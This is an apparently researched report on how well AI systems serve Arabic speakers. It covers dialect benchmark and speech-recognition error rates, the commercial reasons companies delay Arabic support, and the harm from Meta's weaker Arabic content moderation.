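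ALDi doesn't measure which dialect a sentence is in or whether it makes sense. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.53, but when the researchers read the fine-tuned multilingual models' translations, they found that many had the wrong meaning and were in the wrong dialect. In the last column, GPT-5 gave its own translations a higher mark than native speakers' translations. Language models tend to favour their own output, so this is poor evidence that GPT-5 writes better dialect than people do. The low marks for the small models are more believable, because the researchers found adequate agreement between GPT-5's marks and people's on a sample.

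In another task, models had to add one line to a conversation in the dialect of a given country. GlotLID, the language identifier used to build FineWeb2, recognised the right dialect in 50.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lines, 45.4% of GPT-5's, 36.3% of ALLaM-7B's and 1.6% of Hala-9B's. The true figures for the best models are probably higher, because lines in these dialogues average seven words, and a sentence that short can be identical in Syrian and Lebanese. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for MSA, GlotLID also failed to recognise 28% of the lines as MSA. But it made these mistakes with every model's output, so they can't explain the gap between Gemini and Hala.

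Further training on the dialogues raised the share of lines in the right dialect only from 6.4% to 12.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.4% to 17.0% for Gemma 2 9B. A few thousand dialogues from 13 countries are apparently too few to teach a small model how the dialects differ.

### Answering questions about speech

A voice assistant can transcribe what it hears and pass the text to a language model, or it can feed the sound straight into a model trained on audio. Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PolySpeech-100*, tested 22 systems of both kinds. Each system heard a passage, a question and four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. The third system below combines Whisper, an open-weight speech recogniser from OpenAI, with the language model Qwen2.5:

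| Variety | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-Audio-mini | Whisper + Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 94.1% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 70.2% |
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | 98.0% | 81.9% | 74.8% | 56.2% |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 98.0% | 68.6% | 57.1% | 54.9% |
| Egyptian | 93.8% | 71.9% | 71.0% | 55.8% |
| North Levantine | 78.1% | 48.1% | 55.9% | 44.8% |
| Moroccan | 70.3% | 33.8% | 51.9% | 44.8% |

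Gemini scored 24 points lower in Moroccan than in MSA. GPT-Audio-mini scored 54 points lower, which left it not far above guessing. Moroccan is the only Maghrebi variety in the test, so scores in Algerian and Tunisian could be higher or lower.

Gemini's scores for Najdi and Mesopotamian look too high. It scored exactly 98.0% in these and at least a dozen other languages and dialects, from English to Estonian, which suggests an upper limit somewhere in the scoring rather than a real measurement. The dialect audio is also synthetic, read by a text-to-speech program without the hesitations, background noise and slurred words of ordinary talk. Yang and colleagues found that results on synthetic and recorded speech agreed well, but the dialects in that comparison were all Chinese.

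Among the open systems, transcribing the speech first worked better for Arabic. Whisper with Qwen2.5 averaged 62% over the five dialects, compared with 52% for the best open model that processes sound directly. For Chinese dialects, processing the sound directly worked better. The direct models were probably trained on much less Arabic speech than Whisper was.

### Counting errors without a fixed spelling

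To measure transcription itself, researchers compare a program's output with a reference transcript that people have written or corrected. They count the wrong, missing and added words to get the word error rate.

Scoring against a single reference transcript works well in MSA, where each word normally has one correct spelling. In dialect, the reference contains only one of several acceptable spellings. Abo Mokh and colleagues' guidelines for translators list more than 20 spellings of a single Egyptian word meaning "he doesn't say it", all used on the web. The most common is مبيقولهاش, written as one word, followed by ما بيقولهاش, written as two. If the reference has the first and the program outputs the second, the scoring software counts one wrong word and one added word. In a ten-word sentence, that gives a word error rate of 20%, even if the program recognized every word correctly.

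Researchers can reduce the problem by removing vowel marks and treating some similar letters as equal before they compare transcripts. They can also use several reference transcripts for each recording, but they have to pay people to write them.

An easier remedy is to report the character error rate as well, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving both. One older program in its test got 79% of words wrong but only 29% of characters, so much of the output was nearly right. However, a single letter can change a word's meaning. In Lebanese, بيصير means "he becomes", and without its second letter it means "I become".

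### Current error rates

Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, tested twelve speech recognisers in October 2026 on 120 hours of recordings. They work for EchoNova, a company in Dubai, and their own product came first. These are the word error rates of five of the systems:

| Variety | Sada-ASR | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
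| Egyptian | 9.5% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| Kuwaiti | 14.3% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 31.0% |
| Saudi | 14.7% | 16.9% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 31.1% |
| Omani | 16.1% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Syrian | 20.2% | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| Lebanese | 25.0% | 23.1% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 45.4% |

OpenAI's commercial system gets about one word in 13 wrong in MSA and almost one in three in Lebanese.

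The differences between the top two systems come partly from writing conventions. Microsoft's system writes numbers as digits, while the references spell them out. On clips without numbers or Latin letters, Sada-ASR's overall lead shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7. Sada-ASR lost on Lebanese mainly because it often used MSA spellings, such as كثير instead of كتير for "a lot", and left out short or repeated words. When Khaled and colleagues counted letter pairs such as ث and ت as equal, Microsoft's lead on Lebanese fell from 1.9 points to 0.5.

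Spelling can't explain most of the gap between MSA and the dialects, though. A spelling variant usually changes only a letter or two, so if spelling were the main cause, the character error rate would rise much less steeply than the word error rate. But Microsoft's character error rate more than triples, from 3.6% in MSA to 11.8% in Lebanese, and so does its word error rate. The MSA recordings may also be easier to transcribe because people mostly use MSA for prepared speech.

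### One program, three tests

Khaled and colleagues' recordings include no Maghrebi, Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni speech. Sullivan and colleagues cover these varieties with public recordings in 14 dialects, and Ghahroodi and colleagues with new recordings of people describing pictures in 17. All three teams tested Whisper large-v3, which makes it possible to see how much the result depends on the test:

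| Variety | Khaled and colleagues | Sullivan and colleagues | Ghahroodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 14.7% | 15.6% | not tested |
| Egyptian | 28.1% | 35.7% | 56.8% |
| Levantine | 39.6% (Syrian), 45.4% (Lebanese) | 32.5% | 53.5% |
| Iraqi | not tested | 119.9% | 47.5% (with Ahwazi, from Iran) |
| Moroccan | not tested | 120.4% | 50.0% (four Maghrebi dialects) |

An error rate above 100% is possible because added words count as errors, and Whisper sometimes keeps producing text that nobody said.

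Whisper's error rate for Moroccan or Maghrebi speech is more than twice as high in one test as in another, so a figure for "Moroccan" reflects the recordings as much as the dialect. Sullivan and colleagues' Iraqi material includes telephone conversations and their Moroccan material comes from YouTube, while Ghahroodi and colleagues' speakers knew they were recording for a speech project. Ghahroodi and colleagues report only about 50 minutes of speech per dialect and about 50 minutes per speaker, which suggests roughly one speaker for each dialect. Their high figure for Egyptian may therefore reflect one person's voice or microphone.

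Better systems than Whisper have lower error rates, but the rates are still high. The best open models in Sullivan and colleagues' test got 10% of words wrong in MSA, 47% in Najdi, 71% in Mesopotamian and 80% in Moroccan. So real Najdi and Iraqi speech is much harder, at least for open models, than Gemini's 98% on synthetic voices suggests. In Ghahroodi and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had the lowest overall error rate, about 35%, and its rate on Maghrebi speech was no higher.

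In one recent test, Sada-ASR, a strong system, got 41.7% of words wrong on Casablanca, a public collection of YouTube clips in a mix of dialects, including Moroccan and Algerian.

### French and English in the same sentence

Many Arabic speakers mix in words from another language, usually English in Egypt and the Gulf and French in the Maghreb. Some of these words have become part of the dialect, and a recogniser can learn them like any others. The Moroccan version of the hen problem, for example, uses فيرما (*firma*), from the French *ferme*, for "farm". Whole phrases in another language are harder to recognise because the sounds and grammar change mid-speech.

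Scoring also gets harder, because the foreign words can appear in either alphabet. Khaled and colleagues' Lebanese references spell the English word "so" in Arabic letters, as سو. Microsoft's system wrote it in Latin letters 44 times, and each counted as an error. A high error rate on mixed speech may therefore come partly from correct words written in a different alphabet from the reference.

Sullivan and colleagues collected 31 datasets, but only three focus on mixed speech, and those three come from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The team also removed segments written entirely in Latin letters, which would include any complete French sentence. Recognisers may do much worse on the mix of Arabic and French that many Tunisians and Moroccans speak than on the dialect alone, but none of the three teams gives a separate error rate for it.

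### What 134 hours of Saudi television did

The Saudi government's data and AI authority built the Saudi Audio Dataset for Arabic (SADA) with the national broadcasting authority. SADA is unrelated to the automatic speech recognition (ASR) system Sada-ASR. The dataset contains 668 hours of Saudi television in several dialects, some of it noisy, according to *Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models* (Gerazov, Politi and Bratières, 2025).

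In October 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had used part of SADA to retrain one of its speech recognisers. Training on 133.7 hours of Najdi and Hijazi (western Saudi) speech cut the model's errors in Saudi dialects from about 55 to about 30 in every 100 words, according to Arab News' *Saudi dataset cuts AI errors in Arabic dialects* (2026). Over the whole dataset, the word error rate fell from 58.8% to 35.6% and the character error rate from 31.6% to 12.2%. The training took four and a half hours on two processors, and the model also improved in MSA and English.

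The Saudi state news agency wrote this report about a Saudi state project. NVIDIA also seems to have tested the model on the same kind of television speech it was trained on, so the improvement might be smaller on phone calls. But the model was otherwise unchanged, so the result is good evidence that a shortage of dialect recordings caused a large part of the errors. Other systems' results on SADA have also improved. In figures that Khaled and colleagues collected, the word error rate of ElevenLabs's recogniser fell from 49.4% to 34.0% between two versions, and Sada-ASR reached 25.8%. Different teams measured these rates, so they are only roughly comparable.

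### Where the gap is widest

How much worse a model does in written dialect depends most on its size. The Gemma 4 models score lower on maths problems in Moroccan Arabic than in MSA, by 23 points at 2 billion parameters, 18 at 4 billion and 5 at 26 billion. Frontier models do little or no worse in written Egyptian, Jordanian and Emirati Arabic than in MSA, but they still do worse in Moroccan. There are no maths scores for Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic.

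Using a bigger model helps less when the user wants an answer in dialect. GPT-5 understood the dialect conversations as well as the MSA ones, but GlotLID classified its answers as the right country's dialect less than half the time.

Every speech system that Khaled and colleagues tested, including the best commercial ones, did worse in every dialect than in MSA. The order of the dialects is less certain, because Egyptian was the easiest for most of those systems but the hardest for GPT-4o-transcribe in Ghahroodi and colleagues' test. Maghrebi speakers who rely on open models probably get the worst results. In Sullivan and colleagues' test, even the best of these models got 74% of words wrong in Tunisian and 78% in Algerian, so a language model would often receive an unrecognisable version of a spoken question.

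## Which products work less well in Arabic, and why do companies invest less?

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in iPhones, iPads and Macs, works in Danish, which has about six million speakers, but not in Arabic, which has more than 400 million. The best language models handle Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) almost as well as English, so weak models probably aren't the main obstacle. To sell a product in a new language, a company also has to test every feature, translate the menus, find local partners and deal with complaints. It will usually pay for this only if it expects to earn the money back.

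These are the release dates of six products, as of late 2026:

| Product | English | Mandarin | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple's voice assistant) | 2011 | By 2015 | December 2015 |
| Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant) | 2014 | None by 2021 | December 2021 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (an assistant for office software) | 2023 | By 2024 | 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | April 2025 | None |
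| Alexa+ (the new version of Alexa) | Announced February 2025 | None | None |
| Siri AI (the new version of Siri) | September 2026 | None | None |

Arabic became available four years after English in Siri and seven years after in Alexa, but within about a year in Copilot.

### On the phone

Apple Intelligence started in US English only, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.1 brings Apple Intelligence to these eight new languages*. Apple (2025) announced eight more languages for that April, including simplified Chinese, and another eight followed in the autumn. Apple's current support page lists 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. The features work only if the phone and Siri are both set to one of these languages, so anyone who sets an iPhone to Arabic loses message summaries, live translation and most of the other new features.

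tbreak's *Apple Intelligence still does not speak Arabic*, an article on a technology site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), expected most buyers there to run their phones in English instead. Apple had given no date for Arabic. Siri AI also launched in English, and Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that those five languages would follow in October.

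Most Mandarin speakers can't use Apple Intelligence either, even though Apple has built it for Mandarin. It doesn't work in mainland China, where Apple is still dealing with regulatory requirements. In the UAE, by contrast, it works if the phone is set to English.

Older speech features also have gaps. Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability* lists the regional versions of each language that its accessibility features supported in the 2025 software:

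| Feature | English | Mandarin | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the screen aloud | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Controlling the phone by voice | 5 | 2 | 1 (Saudi) |
| Live captions of speech | 6 | Up to 2 | None |
| A synthetic copy of the user's own voice | 1 | 1 | None |

Live captions turn speech into text for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. They depend on speech recognition, the area where Arabic dialects are furthest behind, so Apple may not yet be able to offer them in Arabic at an acceptable quality. Reading Modern Standard Arabic text aloud is easier, and that feature is available.

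### In the living room

Amazon took two years and more than 100 teams to adapt Alexa to Arabic, according to Arab News' *With Hejazi and Najdi dialects, Amazon's Alexa goes hyperlocal in Saudi Arabia*. By then Alexa already worked in eight languages, including Hindi. *Amazon invites Indian users to beta-test a Hindi version of Alexa+* (Constantin, 2026) dates Alexa's Hindi support to September 2019, more than two years before Arabic.

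Arabic Alexa was mainly a product for the Gulf. It understood some phrases from elsewhere, such as the Egyptian way of asking "how many", but it replied only in MSA and Gulf Arabic, an Amazon engineer explained in Times of Oman's *Meet the woman who helped Alexa understand Arabic*. Siri had started with a similar limit. Arabic speakers outside Saudi Arabia and the UAE could use it, but TradeArabia's *Apple releases first Arabic version of Siri* reported that it would not be tailored to their dialects.

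Alexa+, which can hold a conversation and carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant, hasn't reached any Arab country. Amazon (2025) announced it in English in February 2025. Amazon (2026) lists 13 countries where it is on sale, most recently Japan, and promises more than ten others in 2027 without naming them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE should get it after the global rollout, according to tbreak's *New Amazon Echo speakers promise huge bass and smarter Alexa*. Amazon planned to sell the speakers designed for Alexa+ in both countries by the end of 2025, long before the assistant would be available there.

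### At work

Arabic is better supported in office software. It was one of 16 languages that Microsoft added to its Copilot assistant in a second wave, after English and simplified Chinese, according to Thurrott's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Now Supports 16 Additional Languages*. Microsoft says it has broadly tested the output in every supported language and will fix faults that customers report, but this doesn't show how good the Arabic output is. The list of supported languages has one entry for Arabic, with no dialects, and two each for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

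Microsoft also lists about 60 languages for spoken conversations with Copilot on personal accounts, including Arabic, Amharic and Somali but not Yoruba. The published page still contains an editor's question about whether the list applies to work accounts too, so Microsoft's staff may not have been sure.

Copilot can give written answers in Arabic, but not every feature sold with it supports the language. Microsoft's meeting program, Teams, can turn a meeting into a short podcast for people who missed it. These audio recaps used to be available only in English. *Audio Recaps in Teams are now available in additional languages* (Asböck, 2026) lists the nine languages available from June 2026, which include Chinese but not Arabic.

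Customer-service tools exist in Arabic but take more work. Nabil Khalifa, who runs an Egyptian AI consultancy, says in Business Monthly's *Why The Future Of AI Must Include Arabic* (2026) that voice support works relatively well in Arabic, but still worse than in English. Infobip, which sells such tools in the Gulf, says in Arab News' *Teaching machines to speak Arabic* that Arabic chatbots often need more supervision at first and improve sharply after retraining on local conversations. Both companies earn money by adapting AI to Arabic, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but their claims about speech fit the high error rates in the dialects.

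Arabic documents are also hard for AI tools to read because the text runs from right to left while its numbers run from left to right. A program that read a scanned line strictly from right to left would turn 735 into 537. Altassan (2026), in *Arabic AI has a trust problem, not a language problem*, writes that general AI tools handle such pages unreliably, particularly financial records and old files that mix Arabic with English. He heads an AI company in this market and gives no error rates, so it's hard to tell how common these errors are.

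### What another dialect costs

Much of the cost of adding a language is fixed, so it's about the same for a million customers as for a hundred million. In *Alexa MENA's Dr Raf Fatani shares how the brand is delivering* (Bhat, 2023), Amazon's regional manager says the company trained a new model from scratch for every language. For Arabic, it also had to work without dialect dictionaries, and it launched with nearly 200 local services. Large language models have made training for each language much cheaper, because one model now covers dozens of languages. Companies must still pay for testers, local services and support staff.

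Dialects multiply these costs. As an invented example, suppose that supporting one dialect in a voice assistant costs $10 million a year:

| Dialect | Speakers | New customers | Earnings per customer | Total earnings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 30 million | 1.5 million | $20 | $30 million | +$20 million |
| Egyptian | 100 million | 2 million | $4 | $8 million | −$2 million |
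| Sudanese | 40 million | 0.2 million | $2 | $0.4 million | −$9.6 million |

The company would add only Gulf Arabic. If all 170 million people spoke the same dialect, spending $10 million once would bring in $38.4 million, and Sudanese customers would get the product too. A poor community benefits from a rich one's spending when the two share a spoken language, but Arabic speakers get this benefit mainly in MSA.

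Amazon seems to have reasoned similarly. Its manager told Bhat that the company could have tried to win over all Arabic speakers but chose to focus on Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Together, the two countries have about 45 million residents, many of them foreigners who don't speak Arabic, while Egypt has more than 100 million people.

### Who can pay, and who needs Arabic

The same manager put the combined output of the Arabic-speaking countries at $2.5 trillion and the number of native speakers at over 420 million, which works out to about $6,000 per person. Italy has an economy of roughly similar size but only about 59 million people. Among the Arab countries, income per person is more than 50 times as high in Qatar as in Yemen.

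For a company that sells expensive phones, the market is even smaller. When Siri learned Arabic, VentureBeat's *Apple brings Arabic language support to Siri* estimated that about 30 million affluent consumers stood to benefit. Apple then had 17% of the Middle Eastern phone market, according to The National's *Apple releases first Arabic version of Siri*, and much of the growth was in phones under $200, which mostly ran Google's Android. These figures are more than ten years old, but companies still earn less from a cheap phone than from an expensive one.

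Many of the people who can afford an expensive phone also know English. If a customer in Dubai buys the iPhone anyway and sets it to English, Apple doesn't lose the sale by leaving Arabic out. The people who most need an Arabic version are more likely to have a cheap phone and little money for subscriptions.

Low wages also reduce what companies will pay for automation. An Egyptian call-centre worker costs about $478 a month, and Mahmoud Gomaa, whose company sells customer-service AI, told Business Monthly that hiring people is sometimes cheaper than running advanced Arabic AI on a large scale. He attributes this partly to Arabic needing two to three times as many tokens as English, but that figure is out of date for the main current models. Low wages matter more than the token count. A system that costs $600 a month for each worker it replaces would lose money in Cairo, even if it saved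 money in London, where wages are higher.

Income can't be the whole explanation, though, because Apple Intelligence supports Vietnamese, and Vietnam's economy is less than half the size of Saudi Arabia's. Another possible reason is that Apple has put off adapting its layouts for right-to-left scripts. All 16 languages that Apple Intelligence supports can be written from left to right, and Hebrew and Persian are missing as well as Arabic. But Hindi, Russian and Polish are also missing, even though they are written from left to right.

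### Measuring how well the world's speakers are served

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a single number for how well a technology meets demand across languages:

```
M = Σ d_l × u_l
d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ
```

Here u_l is the technology's usefulness in language l, which is its performance divided by the best possible performance. The weight d_l is that language's share of the demand, and n_l is its number of speakers. The choice of the exponent τ (tau) is a judgment about fairness. Every speaker counts equally at τ = 1, every language counts equally at τ = 0, and values in between are a compromise. M runs from 0, where the technology is useless to everyone, to 1, where it is perfect in every language.

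Take a world with three languages:

| Language | Speakers | Usefulness | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | 1.0 | 71.4% | 33.3% |
| B | 400 million | 0.8 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| C | 1 million | 0.2 | 0.07% | 33.3% |

At τ = 1, M is (1,000 × 1.0 + 400 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 1,401, or 0.94. At τ = 0, it is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or 0.67. The choice of τ also changes which improvement a developer should make next. At τ = 1, raising B from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50 times as much to M as perfecting the technology in C. At τ = 0, perfecting it in C adds eight times as much as the same improvement in B.

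If B is Arabic, the score of 0.94 may be too generous. Suppose the technology reaches 0.8 only for the 40 million people whose dialect it was built for, and 0.4 for the other 360 million. M at τ = 1 then falls to 0.84, although a product page would still just list "Arabic". Blasi and colleagues assume that every language has a standard version that all its speakers understand and accept, which they admit is an oversimplification. For question answering, they found only small differences between several Arabic dialects, but performance in all of them was worse than in MSA.

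### Research follows money more than speakers

Blasi and colleagues also asked whether a language's number of speakers or its economic weight better predicts how much research it gets. They searched more than 60,000 papers on language technology for the names of languages. To estimate economic weight, they gave each language a share of its country's output equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl speakers are 1.3% of Mexico's population, for example, so Nahuatl got 1.3% of Mexico's output.

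Economic weight predicted the number of papers with clearly less error than the number of speakers did. But the two measures are closely related, because languages with many speakers tend to have big economies, and the researchers call their conclusion preliminary. They also assume that Nahuatl speakers earn as much as other Mexicans, which probably makes poor communities look richer than they are. The study counted papers rather than products, but the companies' choice of the Gulf over Egypt fits the same pattern.

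The study's count of research on translation to and from English shows where Arabic stands. The speaker numbers leave out people who also speak English:

| Language | Speakers without English | Translation studies |
|---|---|---|
| German | 30 million | 58 |
| Arabic | 205 million | 15 |
| Hindi | 300 million | 4 |
| Bengali | 233 million | 2 |

German had about 26 times as many studies per speaker as Arabic, and Arabic had several times as many as Hindi or Bengali. Researchers also have little career incentive to change this, since papers that covered more languages did not get more citations.

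### The Gulf as a customer

Arabic now has buyers that many languages lack. Gulf governments can pay for AI that works in Arabic, and they need it because, as Altassan points out, Arabic is the language of their contracts, regulations and public services. A ministry therefore can't switch to English as easily as a phone buyer can. For languages such as Swahili and Burmese, a commentary published by CEPA, a policy institute, argues that market forces have not produced the necessary investment.

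Amazon's cloud business plans to open its first group of Saudi data centres in December 2026, according to *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), an announcement from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT). It is also working with HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi state investment fund. Their aims include Arabic language models, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*. But most of this spending is on computing power, which can serve English-language products just as well.

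Household demand also helped persuade Amazon to launch Alexa in Arabic. Its regional manager told Arab News that he won over senior management partly by pointing to thousands of Saudis who were already using Echo speakers, even though the speakers didn't support Arabic. In an Amazon-funded survey reported in GulfTech News' *The Voice-Enabled Home* (2025), 85% of respondents in Saudi Arabia and the UAE had voice assistants at home. Customers in the two countries had given Alexa 175 million commands for lights and other home devices so far that year, about four per resident.

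In Japan, Amazon counted more than 2.6 billion such actions in 12 months, or about 21 per resident. The Gulf figure covers only part of a year, but the difference is big enough to help explain why Japan got Alexa+ first. Arabic speakers outside the Gulf also benefit less from Gulf demand. A Saudi ministry that orders a voice assistant for its citizens will pay for MSA and Saudi dialects, and the assistant will help a caller from Sudan only as far as it can recognize a Sudanese accent.

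## What harm follows from weaker moderation, safeguards and information in Arabic?

A buyer in Dubai can set an iPhone to English, but a Palestinian who writes in Arabic on Facebook can't choose which software checks the post. That software's mistakes may silence the writer or leave abuse online. Since 2021, outsiders have been examining how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates Arabic, so the harm is best documented there. Most of the evidence on chatbots is test scores.

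### How one program makes both kinds of mistake

A moderation classifier is a program that scores how likely each post is to break a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. People label example posts as allowed or forbidden, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match their labels. Elswah (2024) explains in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* that such systems can remove a post automatically if its score is high enough, and otherwise pass it to a human moderator.

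A classifier trained mostly on MSA or other languages learns little about dialect words. It gives a low score to an insult that only Moroccans use, so the insult stays up. It may also give a high score to a harmless phrase because the phrase appeared mainly in forbidden examples. Content creators in the Maghreb told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People say this in prayer and to express joy, but it also occurs in terrorist material. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody who knew the everyday use had been involved in training the company's model.

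Changing the score at which a post comes down doesn't solve the problem. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts break the rules:

| Variety | Forbidden posts removed | Allowed posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| Dialect, same threshold | 50 | 396 | 89% |
| Dialect, lower threshold | 80 | 990 | 93% |

At the same threshold, the classifier misses more forbidden posts and removes more allowed ones in dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic. The company can lower the threshold until the classifier catches 80 forbidden posts again, but the classifier then removes ten times as many allowed posts as in Modern Standard Arabic.

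Companies rarely publish their actual moderation error rates. Politico reported in 2021, based on leaked internal documents, that Facebook's programs for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong. The figure is for software that is now old.

The labels can be wrong too. According to Elswah, the firms that label data for social media companies often assign Arabic data to annotators without matching their dialects. The word قرعة (*qar'a*), for example, means a water bottle in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. An annotator who misreads a threat or a joke in the same way passes the mistake on to the classifier.

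### May 2021 in Israel and Palestine

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board, which is funded by Meta but rules independently on appeals against Meta's decisions, called for an outside examination. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings in September 2022.

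BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta's software also flagged potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, which draw on US terrorism lists that focus disproportionately on Muslim groups, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, and with fewer Hebrew-speaking moderators than before, Meta missed more forbidden posts in Hebrew.

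Arabic speakers were therefore worse off in one respect because Meta had built a tool for their language. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and reviewers who didn't know it well had helped produce the training data. BSR did not measure this difference. It also had no figures for how many posts in each language broke the rules, so the higher removal rate alone can't prove unequal treatment. The evidence of harm comes from the individual posts BSR examined, which included clear moderation errors.

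Each wrongful removal could count as a "strike" against the account, and strikes could make a user's later posts harder to find. Wrongful strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed. BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share their experiences as they happened. It did not estimate how many people this affected.

Language software was only part of the cause. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid #AlAqsa from search results, although people were using the hashtag for the mosque in Jerusalem. Cases also rose up to tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them. BSR found no sign of intentional bias.

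### Moderators who don't know the dialect

Elswah's study covers Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. She interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators, ran five focus groups and surveyed 111 internet users. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), the US organisation that published the study, has since compared her results with work on Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua.

Moderators at Meta and TikTok told Elswah that they received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, and that this often led to errors. One said that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. Time pressure probably added to the errors. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. Moderators earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, and many described lasting trauma from what they had watched. When experienced moderators leave, their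 replacements have to learn the rules and dialects from the beginning.

About 41% of the people surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Of those who had reported other people's posts, about half were dissatisfied with the response, mostly because the post stayed up. Users commonly believed that platforms took posts down for political reasons, but their belief is weak evidence because the sample is small and users can't see why a post was removed. The moderators' accounts are better evidence because the moderators made the decisions.

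Some users now evade moderation software by writing Arabic without its dots, which readers can usually still understand. This stops working when a company retrains its classifiers, and until then people who post abuse can use it equally well.

### Five reviews of one post

In 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men, with a caption saying it wanted to reclaim them. Meta's rules allowed this. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), five moderators reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth confirmed the removal. All five were fluent Arabic speakers, so better knowledge of Arabic alone would not have prevented the mistake. The post was restored only because a Meta employee happened to notice the case.

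The moderators worked from English instructions, and the Board asked Meta to translate them into Arabic. Meta refused in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, saying that all its reviewers read English and that translations would lag behind the constantly changing rules. The concern about consistency is reasonable, but without a translation, moderators have to apply English explanations of irony and insult to Arabic posts.

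The Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) describes another case, in which Meta missed abuse. A user in Iraq posted a photo of a Syrian activist with bruises on her face and body. The caption joked that her husband had beaten her because she had written to ask him for a veil (خمار, *khimar*) but left out a dot, so he read "donkey" (حمار, *himar*). The post had about 20,000 views. Someone reported it three times, but no moderator looked at it within 48 hours and the system closed the reports automatically. Meta had a bullying classifier for "General Language Arabic", but the post still stayed up for nearly two years. Judging it requires reading the picture and the joke together, which would have been difficult for older software in any language.

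The most far-reaching case concerned the word *shaheed* (شهيد). It is usually translated as "martyr", but it can also refer to someone who dies in an accident or a natural disaster, and some families use it as a name. Meta removed every post that applied the word to a person on its list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably caused more removals than any other on its platforms, according to the Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*. The company also accepted that it had been removing posts that didn't praise anyone, particularly posts by Arabic speakers.

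The ban also missed some of the posts it was meant to catch. *Shaheed*, a paper by CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, describes a check of 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and were probably antisemitic. Posts praising dangerous people were easy to find among them.

In July 2024, Meta agreed to end the blanket ban. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) reports that Meta would allow the word unless the post broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Moderators and software now have to judge the context, which Meta had worried would be impractical for so many posts.

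### What Meta has changed

BSR had made 21 recommendations, including one to send Arabic posts to people who understand the dialect. Meta considered building a dialect-specific classifier, but decided to add software that identifies the dialect of a post (Meta, 2023). Meta (2024) reported that it was still working on the routing. The system started in November 2024, more than two years after the recommendation, according to Meta (2025). The company expects the system to reduce errors but gives no error rates. The system is likely to misdirect some posts, because even good software struggles to tell dialects apart in a short comment.

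Meta counts 16 of the recommendations as fully implemented, although its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation and four of the measures were already in place by September 2022. It has dropped plans to give users more specific reasons for removals and to track hate speech by the group it targets. Meta now has a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. Even so, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in its 2024 statement *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little inflammatory content in Hebrew. Paul (2024) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Meta had a system for checking moderation quality in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

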